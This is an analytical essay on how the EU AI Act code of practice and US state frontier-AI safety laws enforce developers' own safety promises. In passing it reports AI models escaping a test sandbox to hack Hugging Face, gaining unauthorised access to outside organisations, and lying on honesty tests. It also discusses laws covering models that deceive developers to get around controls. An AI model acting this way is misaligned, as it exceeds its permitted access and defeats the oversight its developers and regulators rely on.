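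The looser reading has some support. On 1 August 2025 the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, published assessments finding that the code adequately covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55. On its page about the code, the Commission also tells signatories that they can show compliance "by adhering to the code". A regulator would find it awkward to claim that a company broke the law when the company had carried out every measure the regulator approved. In practice the code may therefore work much like a presumption.

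The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, rejects the stronger claim. Recital 41 states that codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and "do not grant a presumption of conformity". A recital explains a law and is not binding, but this one confirms what the wording of the articles already suggested.

The difference could matter if a signatory ran every test in the code and its model still had a dangerous ability that the tests had missed. If the company had a presumption in its favour, the AI Office would have to overcome it before demanding changes. Without one, the company's adherence is probably strong evidence, which the AI Office weighs with everything else. The difference matters less when the Commission wants to impose a fine, because it must then find that the company broke the law intentionally or negligently. It would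 struggle to show negligence by a company that had carefully followed an officially approved code.

### What "general validity" would have added

The Act lets companies rely on an "approved" code but originally did not make clear who had to approve it. The old Article 56(6), reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, described two separate steps. The AI Office and the AI Board would assess whether the code was adequate. The Commission could then approve the code and give it "a general validity within the Union" through an implementing act, which is a formal decision made with a committee of national representatives.

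The Commission at first suggested, in its published answers to common questions, that signatories needed the second step before they could rely on the code. In its guidelines of 18 July 2025, it took the more practical view that the adequacy assessment was enough. The two documents conflicted on the code's legal effect when companies were about to sign it.

It was unclear what general validity would have done. In EU data protection law, the same phrase means that an approved code applies across the Union and not only in one country. That would have added little here, because the Commission already supervises model providers throughout the EU. A bolder interpretation was that the code would have become the only acceptable way to show compliance, so even companies that had refused to sign would have had to follow it.

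The July 2026 amendment removed the power to formally approve a code because, according to a recital, a code with such limited effect did not need formal approval. The recital also confirms that companies can rely on a code the Commission has assessed as adequate (it cites Article 54(2), apparently a slip for Article 55(2)). Companies can therefore still use alternative means of compliance. The Commission can still impose common rules if it finds a code inadequate, which gives developers a reason to keep the code adequate.

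### What a developer gains by signing

The European Commission promised in 2025 to focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they adhere to the code. According to its *General FAQ*, signatories also benefit from "increased trust" because they are open about their measures. During the first year, the Commission would treat a signatory that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith.

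Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider for infringing the Act, but not for breaking the code alone, because the code is not part of the Act. A signatory that skipped one of the code's measures could argue, as a non-signatory would, that it met the legal duty in another way. But the AI Office would be harder to persuade if the signatory had told it that it was following the code.

Signing the code may also affect the size of a fine. The current wording of the European Commission's *Article 101* requires the Commission to take code commitments into account when it sets the amount. The guidelines treat them as a possible reason to reduce a fine, and most lawyers expect them to work that way, but the article doesn't specify whether they should lower or raise it. A company that promised to report security breaches within five days and then concealed one might reasonably look worse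 than a company that never made the promise.

AI developers have less to gain by leaving the code than Australian supermarkets had by leaving theirs, because withdrawing would have freed a supermarket from the rules altogether. A developer that withdraws still has every duty in the Act and has to find another way to prove that it meets them.

The number of signatories has fallen slightly. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported the first group on the day the Commission published the adequacy assessments. By 9 September 2026, the Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Several small firms were no longer listed, including Accexible, which had still been on the list in April. Some of them may never have provided a general-purpose model, in which case their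 departure did little to weaken the code. The image-model developer Black Forest Labs had joined. Meta, Nvidia and the large Chinese developers, such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, were not on the list.

### How Meta and xAI chose differently

Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the code. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, argued that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. The code does go into more detail than the Act, which requires a company to assess and mitigate systemic risks but doesn't mention, for example, a five-day deadline for reporting a breach. A company might prefer to decide for itself how to meet the Act's requirements. In September 2026 Meta signed the White House accord, which is shorter and isn't enforced by a regulator.

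Because Meta refused to sign the code, it must show "alternative adequate means" of compliance. In its guidelines, the Commission says it expects non-signatories to report their measures to the AI Office, and suggests that they compare these with each of the code's measures and explain any gaps. For example, a company that tests a model using only its own staff would need to show why this is as good as the outside evaluation in the code. The Commission also says non-signatories should expect more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office knows less about how these companies work.

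The code therefore becomes the benchmark even for companies that reject it, somewhat as EN 71-1 does for a toymaker that wants to use its own tests. This resembles comply or explain, but it improves on the British version because the AI Office has staff whose job is to read the explanations and can demand evidence, whereas British shareholders often ignored poor ones. But the explanations are not normally public, so nobody outside the Commission can check Meta's explanations for vague excuses, as academics could with British annual reports.

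xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the safety and security chapter. It objected strongly to the rest, especially the copyright rules. The Commission accepted this and stated on its page about the code that xAI would have to demonstrate compliance on transparency and copyright by alternative means. The Act doesn't clearly provide for such a choice. Article 56(7) lets companies without systemic-risk models limit themselves to the duties that apply to all providers, which is the opposite of what xAI did.

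The code's three chapters are now in effect separate codes, and a developer can choose which to sign. No one is likely to challenge this in court, because the companies like the flexibility and the Commission would rather a developer sign one chapter than none. But it weakens the code as a whole, because a developer can sign the chapter that suits its public image and negotiate privately over the others.

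### The sample pledge under the EU code

Suppose the sample pledge's developer, which released a high-risk model without the promised safeguards report, has also signed the code's safety chapter. Whether it has broken the code depends mainly on what it sent to the AI Office.

If the model poses systemic risk as the Act defines it, the code requires a report that covers the safeguards. This largely removes the two weak points in the pledge ("we rate" and "a report"), because the requirement doesn't depend on the developer's own rating and the code sets out what the report must contain. But the code normally requires the developer to give the report to the AI Office, not to the public. It calls for a published summary only as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. A developer could therefore comply with the code but break its pledge by giving the AI Office a thorough report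 and publishing nothing.

If the developer wrote the pledge into its safety framework, the AI Office would learn that the developer had broken it, because signatories have to review their frameworks at least once a year and record any departures from them, with reasons. The Office might not find out until many months after the release, and the developer would not automatically owe a fine.

A developer that has not signed the code doesn't have to write a report in the code's format, but the Act still requires it to keep technical documentation on how it tested a systemic-risk model and to hand this over on request. When it compares its measures with the code, it has to explain the missing report. It might argue that its existing documents contain the same information, and the AI Office might well agree. A developer does not break the AI Act simply by failing to keep a promise on its website,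 whether or not it has signed the code.

### Promises that become binding during an investigation

The Act does have a way to make a company's own promise enforceable. Before deciding whether to demand changes to a systemic-risk model, the AI Office can open a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers commitments that would reduce the risk, Article 93(3) lets the Commission make them binding by decision and close the matter. The Commission can reopen the case if the developer doesn't keep them. The sample pledge could become an enforceable duty this way, almost word for word, if publishing a safeguards report would help reduce the risk.

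The July 2026 amendment created a similar power for AI systems, such as a chatbot that a company builds on its own model. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) lists it among the AI Office's new tools. A company that breaks one of these binding commitments can face a fine, plus penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay.

The Commission doesn't appear to have used either power yet, but EU competition law has had the same mechanism for two decades. In 2009 Microsoft settled a case by promising to show Windows users a screen where they could choose a web browser, and the Commission made the promise binding. From May 2011 to July 2012 a version of Windows left the screen out, and about 15 million people never saw it. Microsoft called the omission a technical error, but the Commission fined it €561 million in 2013. The fine shows that the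 Commission can enforce such promises. However, the omission lasted 14 months, and the Commission had relied largely on Microsoft to report on its own compliance. A missing safety test inside an AI laboratory would be much harder to notice than a missing screen on millions of computers.

### The AI Office's powers and resources

Enforcement started a year after the duties took effect. Models released from 2 August 2025 had to comply at once, but the Commission could not demand information, access or recalls until 2 August 2026 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

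The AI Office can now request documents, test a model itself or through independent experts, and ask a company to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model's sale in the EU, or have the company withdraw or recall it. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million. A start-up with a turnover of €50 million could owe up to €15 million, or 30% of its turnover. The Commission must keep any fine proportionate.

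*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out procedures for the European Commission to evaluate models and fine their developers. When the Commission evaluates a model, it can ask for as much access as the developer's own employees have, including to the model weights and source code. It can also make the developer switch off logs that would reveal what the evaluators did, so that the developer can't use them to prepare for the next evaluation. In an emergency, it can keep a model off the market based on an initial review of the evidence. Before any fine, the developer gets at least 21 days to respond to the preliminary findings.

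Fairly few people would use these powers. The AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, and many of them worked on promoting AI, not supervising it. The Commission was hiring when enforcement began, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. The July 2026 amendment requires "adequate resources" for the office but leaves the amount to the normal budget process, so it doesn't guarantee any particular number of engineers.

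The European Commission gets some help from outsiders. *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a panel of 60 independent scientists and a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of Oxford University. The Commission also announced a secure channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build products on someone else's model. The whistleblower channel may be the most useful, since often only a developer's employees know whether it kept a safety promise.

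### The first requests for information

Before the powers took effect, *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts* (Borak, 2026) reported that the AI Office was expected to start with issues such as safety and security. The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) describes a document titled "Simple request for information" that was harder to answer than its title suggested. It assumed that companies had already prepared their documentation and had either signed the code or found another way to meet the code's three chapters. Providers of systemic-risk models also received questions about their duties under Article 55. Mätzler's firm represents model providers, so he sees the process from their side. He found the supervision before August "very cooperative".

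By then the AI Office had more urgent matters to ask about. During the summer an OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models and datasets. An Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told journalists that it was high time for the companies to "get their house in order". According to Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, he added that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases.

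dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on 9 October that the Commission had demanded information from both companies after the incidents. They had earlier handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient, according to a Euronews report that Constantin (2026), in *AI must remain under human direction*, summarises. It is not clear whether the demands were part of the August requests or came later. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, described the requests as covering security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The security questions included whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

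*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), citing the news site Rapporteur, says that in November the Commission was still asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. By early December it had not announced a fine or a recall.

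The AI Office has reason to spend three months on letters, even if that looks slow. It needs the facts before it can use its stronger powers, and a company can be fined just for answering misleadingly. A more serious worry is whether the office can check the answers. In an open letter that Uuk describes, The Future Society, other campaign groups and two members of the European Parliament wrote that the most demanding duties rest on what companies declare about themselves, and urged the EU to build the capacity to verify it. The PIP breast implant scandal is a good reason to take them seriously, since the certifier there also relied on the documents it was given.

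### Whether the Act covers a model that is still being tested

The incidents have exposed a possible gap in the law. Article 2(8) excludes from the Act research, testing and development of a model before the company puts it on the market. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act still covers a model that escapes during a test, and Constantin reports that some lawyers think it does not.

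The exclusion has an exception for testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a trial of an AI system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory. The accidental escape fits that definition poorly, even though the agent broke into a real company, because nobody intended it to attack Hugging Face.

Article 55 gives the Commission a better argument. It requires providers of systemic-risk models to assess and mitigate risks that may come from developing the models, as well as from selling or using them. Legislators would probably not have mentioned development if everything before release were exempt. The Commission's guidelines likewise treat a model's life as starting with its main training run.

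The company's obligations may depend on which models were involved. If the escaped agent ran on a model the company already sold in Europe, the company had duties for that model, and the AI Office can ask whether it met them. If the model was purely internal, the case for the exemption looks much stronger. According to Cornelißen, the Commission declined to discuss which versions were available in the EU.

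OpenAI and Anthropic both signed the code's safety chapter, which commits them to managing risks throughout a model's life, including before release. But the European Commission can fine them only for breaking the AI Act. If a court decided that the Act does not apply to models under test, their pre-release commitments would go beyond the law, and breaking them would carry no direct penalty.

### How two other codes compare

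The closest precedent for the EU code is the Code of Practice on Disinformation, which online platforms and advertisers first signed in 2018 and strengthened in 2022. It had no legal force until the EU passed the Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms. In February 2025 the Commission and the national regulators recognised it as a code of conduct under that law, effective 1 July 2025.

Signing the disinformation code, like signing the AI code, doesn't create a presumption of compliance. But very large platforms must pay for an independent audit every year, and since July 2025 the auditors have had to check whether the platforms kept their commitments under the disinformation code. AI developers don't have to undergo such an audit. If a platform refuses to take part in the disinformation code without properly explaining why, the regulator may count this against it when deciding whether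 it broke the law.

Some companies reacted by promising less. Twitter, now called X, had already left the disinformation code in May 2023. In January 2025, shortly before the code's status changed, Google told the Commission that it would not add fact-checks to search results or YouTube videos and would drop the code's fact-checking commitments. Companies may drop commitments as a voluntary code gains legal weight, especially if they can choose which ones to accept.

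Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 gives its codes a stronger effect. The communications regulator, Ofcom, writes codes on how websites and apps should deal with illegal content and protect children. The law treats a company as having complied with a duty if it carries out the measures a code recommends for that duty. A company may use other measures, but it must record in writing which recommendations it did not follow, what it did instead, and how that meets the law. Ofcom can ask to see this record.

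| Code | Effect of following it | What a company must do if it doesn't follow it | Highest fine under the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code for general-purpose AI | Helps to demonstrate compliance | Show alternative adequate means to the AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |
| EU disinformation code | Can count as a way of reducing risk; auditors check it | Reduce the risks in another way | 6% of worldwide turnover |
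| Online Safety Act codes | Counts as compliance | Record the departures and the alternatives | 10% of worldwide revenue or £18 million |

The British rule gives companies certainty that the EU code does not fully provide, but it also gives them little reason to do more than the British code requires. Campaigners have complained that a platform can know about a danger and do nothing without penalty if the code doesn't mention it. That would be a bigger problem for AI, because models change so fast that a code for them will often be out of date. The EU's weaker wording at least lets the AI Office act when a company has followed the code but its model is still dangerous.

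In October 2025, Ofcom issued its first fine under the Act, £20,000 against the American message board 4chan, for failing to answer requests for information rather than for poor safety measures. 4chan's lawyers said it would not pay, and it had already sued Ofcom in an American court. The AI Office has more leverage over the large AI developers than Ofcom has over 4chan, because most of them have staff, customers and revenue in Europe that they would not want to lose. It has less leverage over a developer that posts its model online from another continent and ignores the office's requests.

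## State laws that hold developers to their own safety frameworks

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest AI developers to write a safety framework, publish it and follow it. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty against a developer that breaks its own framework, whereas the European Commission can fine developers for breaking the AI Act but usually not for breaking their own promises. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect in January 2027. None of the three laws sets a level of safety that models must reach, so each developer decides what rules to put in its framework.

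### The idea of enforced self-regulation

The legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite set out the theory in *Responsive Regulation* (1992), calling it enforced self-regulation. Each company writes rules to suit its own business, and a regulator approves them or sends them back if they are too weak. A compliance group inside the company checks whether staff follow the rules and must tell the regulator if managers overrule it. Breaking the approved rules is illegal. Ayres and Braithwaite expected such rules to fit each company better than general regulations and to change faster, but warned that companies might write rules that helped them evade the spirit of the law. American coal mining already used a version of this system. A mine operator must develop and follow a plan for supporting the mine's roof, and a federal official must approve the plan.

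SB 53 does not require developers to get their frameworks approved, so no California official can reject one for being too weak. Developers can write their own rules, as Ayres and Braithwaite proposed, but without the main check in that proposal.

### Which developers and risks SB 53 covers

SB 53 replaced a tougher bill, SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* lists provisions the legislature dropped, including annual outside audits, a requirement that developers be able to shut a model down completely, and penalties of up to 30% of a model's computing cost for repeat violations.

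The law applies to "frontier developers", meaning those that have trained or begun training a model with more than 10^26 calculations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Only large frontier developers need a framework. A developer is large if it and its affiliates had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Smaller frontier developers must still publish basic facts about each new model and report critical safety incidents. The penalty clause in AGORA's copy of the statute mentions only large developers, so a smaller one that ignored its duties would break the law without risking a civil penalty under it.

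The framework has to deal with catastrophic risk. This means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind:

- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- The model carries out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight.
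- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

This definition would not cover a chatbot that gave bad medical advice to thousands of people, one at a time, no matter how many of them it harmed.

### The ten topics

A large developer's framework must describe how the developer approaches ten topics:

1. Using national and international standards and accepted industry practice
2. Setting thresholds for when a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and checking models against them
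3. Reducing the risks that those checks reveal
4. Reviewing the checks and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company
5. Bringing in outsiders to assess the risks and the safeguards
6. Updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model needs a new public report
7. Protecting unreleased model weights from theft and tampering
8. Spotting and responding to critical safety incidents
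9. Making sure that staff carry out these processes
10. Managing catastrophic risks from the company's own use of its models, including models that get around oversight

The word "approaches" is loose enough that a developer could probably cover the fifth topic by writing that it consults outsiders when it finds this useful. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet the law, comes close to this. It states that OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input from external experts", wording that a developer can hardly violate.

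### Complying with the framework and changing it

The statute requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its framework. "Implement" and "comply with" cover different failures. If a framework calls for an outside security review of every model, a developer that never hires reviewers has failed to implement it, while one that hires them but releases one model before they finish has failed to comply with it.

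A framework with numerical limits is much easier to enforce. In August 2025, before SB 53 took effect, xAI published a framework that barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on an honesty test. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. xAI argued that the limit did not apply to a model for writing code. Under SB 53, the attorney general could ask a court whether the framework contained such an exception.

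The developer must review its framework at least once a year and can change it at any time. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. No official has to approve the change, and the statute sets no standard for the justification. This part of the law works like a comply-or-explain rule and has the same weakness, which is that nobody is specifically responsible for reading the explanation.

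SB 53 also prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they are following their frameworks. The law exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances, so an honest but careless statement is not protected. The exemption covers only statements. A developer that breaks its framework because it honestly misread the rules is still in violation, although the penalty must reflect the violation's severity.

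### Penalties and detection

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. The statute doesn't define what counts as a single violation, so it is unclear whether a developer that skipped a promised test on five models would owe up to $1 million or up to $5 million. Either amount is small for these companies. Gallagher, of the watchdog group the Midas Project, noted that investors valued OpenAI at $730 billion. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of worldwide turnover is far higher for a company of that size. A developer probably has more to fear from the publicity of a lawsuit and from having to hand over internal documents than from the penalty.

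The attorney general first has to find out about the violation. Some evidence will be public, because a large developer has to publish a transparency report by the time it releases each new frontier model. The report summarises the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the involvement of outside evaluators and the other steps it took under its framework. The developer also sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessments of the risks from using its models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it sets.

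Employees may be a better source. Those who work on critical safety risks can report violations to the attorney general, and the developer is barred from punishing them for it. If an employee sues for retaliation and shows that the report contributed to it, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. From January 2027, the attorney general must publish an anonymised summary of these reports each year, which may give the first real indication of how often employees think their companies break the rules.

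### No minimum level of safety

A developer can comply with SB 53 even if its safety framework is weak, as long as the framework covers the ten required topics and the developer follows it. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said developers must "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan" of their choice and be honest about it.

Developers' frameworks varied a great deal before the law took effect. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve of them against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest at 34% and Cohere's lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. Low scores are not surprising, since those industries have had decades longer to develop their methods. Still, because a law like California's holds developers to their own frameworks, Cohere would have had far fewer promises to keep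 than Anthropic.

According to Gallagher, the policy analyst Dean Ball thinks leaving the standard open is arguably a strength, because the technology changes too fast for legislators to define best practices. He is probably right that technical thresholds don't belong in a statute. But legislators could have had a third party set the thresholds instead of leaving them to developers. Gallagher points to American accounting, where an independent board writes the standards and a federal regulator oversees the board. Another option would be the approval step in Ayres and Braithwaite's scheme, though the approving official would need to know enough about AI to recognise a weak framework.

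### How New York and Illinois differ

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 did set a minimum standard. It banned the release of a frontier model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Governor Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's. The maximum penalty for a first violation will now be $1 million. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared the three state laws in July 2026 and found that New York requires a more detailed framework than California does, and that both newer laws require faster incident reports than California's.

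| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Framework duty starts | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
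| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |

Illinois's audit is the biggest difference. Each year, a large developer must hire an outside auditor with expertise in frontier model safety and no financial interest in the company. The auditor's fee may not depend on the findings. The developer must provide all the materials the auditor reasonably needs, though it can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and make no copies. The auditor then reports whether the developer has substantially complied, explains any material departures and assesses the company's internal controls. Within 30 days the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, which the 2026 White House accord does not require.

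As METR reads the law, the auditor checks whether the developer wrote, published and followed its framework and released the required reports, not whether its models are safe. If the framework says only that the developer "may" consult experts, the auditor would have to record full compliance on that point even if the developer consulted none.

Congress could also override all three laws. SB 53 does not apply where it conflicts with federal law or with the terms of a developer's contract with a federal agency. According to Gallagher, the White House recommended in March 2026 that Congress pre-empt state AI laws but did not propose a federal requirement for safety frameworks.

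### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public test of SB 53 came five weeks after the law took effect. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it treated as "High" in cybersecurity. That rating roughly means a model can automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or find and exploit important flaws. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had not put in place the safeguards its own framework required for such a model (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

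The dispute is over one row of a table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's main safety framework. One column describes the dangers of a High-capability model, and the next lists the safeguards. The safeguards column requires protection against misalignment, meaning a model that pursues aims its developer did not intend, for "large-scale internal deployment", with no further condition. But the dangers column describes models that bypass OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long operation without human direction.

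OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, called this wording ambiguous. OpenAI said it had meant to require the misalignment safeguards only for a High model that also had long-range autonomy. It had seen no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had this ability, so it considered the safeguards unnecessary. A spokesperson told Nolan that OpenAI was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53".

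On the wording alone, the critics have the better argument. Someone checking which safeguards a High model needs would find a plain requirement in the table's safeguards column. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode wrote that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. OpenAI's reading does have some support in the text, because the table calls its safeguards "risk-specific" and the only listed risk that misalignment safeguards would address is the one that mentions autonomy.

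OpenAI also had trouble showing that the model lacked long-range autonomy. It acknowledged in the system card that it had no robust test for this and relied on substitutes. The model's performance in simulated cyberattacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and US government testers saw it keep making progress over tens of hours. But it solved none of the challenges in an outside company's test of multi-stage attacks.

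OpenAI treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that rating out, but it treated long-range autonomy as absent because it had no proof of it. If it had been equally cautious about both, the safeguards would have applied even on its own reading. OpenAI monitored its staff's use of the model, but only after the fact, and it conceded that this monitoring would not have been adequate for a formal report on internal safeguards.

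If a framework is unclear, a court would have to decide whether to read it in favour of the state or the developer, and SB 53 has no specific rule on this. Judges often read an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, which would favour the state. If unclear wording were always an excuse, a developer could also protect itself by drafting its framework badly. But judges are reluctant to penalise anyone for breaking an unclear rule, which would favour OpenAI. The legislature asked for SB 53 to be read liberally to serve its purposes, so the state probably has a slight advantage overall.

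If the note in the system card only clarified what the framework had always meant, OpenAI had nothing more to publish. But if the note changed the rule, and the Preparedness Framework was the document that SB 53 made binding, OpenAI had to publish a revised framework and a justification within 30 days. The attorney general's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

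### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 made it clearer which document the law enforces. OpenAI identifies it as its framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of its framework under the EU code. The older Preparedness Framework stayed in use. When OpenAI announced the new document, it called the older one the foundation of its approach, including for practices that go beyond the law.

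A company has good reasons to keep two documents. The Preparedness Framework covers harm on the order of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, while SB 53 starts at 50 casualties or $1 billion. A company may also want to experiment with internal rules without risking a penalty each time it gets one wrong. Anthropic also has a separate, thinner framework for SB 53. But keeping two documents lets a company do its real assessments under the one that the law doesn't enforce.

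In September, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year, according to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). The legal framework describes risk tiers from one to three, but OpenAI had not published a tier for any major model released since May, including GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. It had assessed those models under the Preparedness Framework and given Astra the highest rating, "critical", for cybersecurity. OpenAI again replied that it was confident in its compliance. It said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation and the newer document showed how its practices matched particular legal requirements.

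The allegation is weaker for some risks than for others. For cyberattacks, the second and third tiers in OpenAI's legal framework repeat the Preparedness Framework's definitions of "High" and "Critical" almost word for word, so a reader who knows that Astra is Critical can work out that it belongs in tier three. The same is broadly true of biological and chemical weapons. For harmful manipulation, the legal framework sets no tiers and describes the company's approach as exploratory, so OpenAI had no tier to publish.

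The Midas Project's best argument concerns loss of control. The legal framework has three tiers for this risk, ranging from a model that deceives people only when heavily prompted to one that humans can't reliably monitor. The older Preparedness Framework has no matching category, except for its section on AI self-improvement, so an assessment under it doesn't show which tier a model belongs in.

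OpenAI's legal framework also leaves it some room, because it commits OpenAI to using tiers only "where appropriate and practicable" and describes most of the loss-of-control tiers as exploratory. But it also states that OpenAI currently estimates the severity and probability of loss-of-control risks. If OpenAI made such an estimate for Astra as part of its risk assessment, SB 53 required it to publish a summary of the results. If it made none, it seems not to have followed its framework. To rebut this, OpenAI would have to show that its system cards already contained the substance of the assessment under another heading, which is possible but would need explanation.

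### The July escape and the state's response

By then, OpenAI had already lost control of its models, which escaped their sandbox (a sealed-off test environment) in July and hacked Hugging Face. OpenAI disclosed the incident, though SB 53 did not require the company to report it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026).

The gap comes from the definition of a critical safety incident. Most of its categories require a death, an injury or harm on a catastrophic scale, and the hack caused none of these. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and must show materially increased catastrophic risk. Exploiting a software flaw is not obviously deception, and a developer would have some grounds to dispute whether the other conditions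 were met.

In August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. It proposed that developers monitor these models for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. The proposal is sensible, though OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 and did not support SB 53 until after Newsom had signed it. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, called the law's failure to cover the hack a mistake.

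The duty to follow a framework might still apply where the reporting rule does not. The statute's tenth topic is internal use, and OpenAI says in its legal framework that "model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress by default", meaning limited access to outside networks. The state could ask whether that was true of the models that escaped. The escape alone would not prove the statement false, because a sandbox can be in place and still fail, and OpenAI never promised that its sandboxes would hold.

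Fortune (2026) reported that some experts again doubted whether OpenAI had properly implemented its safeguards against misalignment in large-scale internal use. The same safeguards were at issue in February, and they were meant to address dangers that included a model escaping its sandbox. The July incident involved a different model from GPT-5.3-Codex, so it doesn't prove that OpenAI broke its framework with GPT-5.3-Codex, but it makes OpenAI's narrow reading of the requirement look unwise.

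California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in August and said his office was also monitoring the AI industry's compliance with state law. At the end of September he served a subpoena on OpenAI, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). In November he sued the company over its cybersecurity incidents, as his office announced in *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). His office does not appear to have published a view on the disputed safeguards or the missing tiers.

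### The sample pledge under SB 53

The legal effect of the sample pledge, to publish a safeguards report before releasing a high-risk model, depends mostly on where the developer put it. If the pledge appears only on an ordinary web page, the duty to comply with the framework doesn't cover it. The ban on misleading statements might cover it if the developer never intended to keep the pledge, but a developer that intended to keep it and later changed its mind could argue that it had acted in good faith.

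If a large developer wrote the pledge into its framework, the state has a strong case. The attorney general has to show that the developer rated the model high-risk, released it and published no report, but not that anyone was hurt or misled. The developer could owe up to $1 million, and perhaps as much again if it failed to publish the transparency report that SB 53 requires for every new frontier model. The transparency report alone might not fulfil the pledge, because it has to summarise the developer's risk assessments but needn't describe the safeguards in any detail.

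Putting the pledge in the framework also narrows the loophole in the words "we rate", because the framework has to describe the thresholds the developer uses. If it defines a high-risk model by a test score, the developer can't simply call a model that reaches that score medium-risk. The pledge still requires only "a report", and a single page would probably satisfy it.

The developer could also amend its framework before releasing the model. Suppose it deletes the pledge on Monday, releases the model on Tuesday, and publishes the new framework with a justification three weeks later. It has met the 30-day deadline for publishing changes and can argue that no rule required a report on Tuesday. The attorney general could reply that the law enforces the published framework, which still contained the pledge on the day of release. The developer would answer that the 30-day period would be pointless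 if changes took effect only on publication. Both arguments are reasonable, and the statute doesn't settle which is correct.

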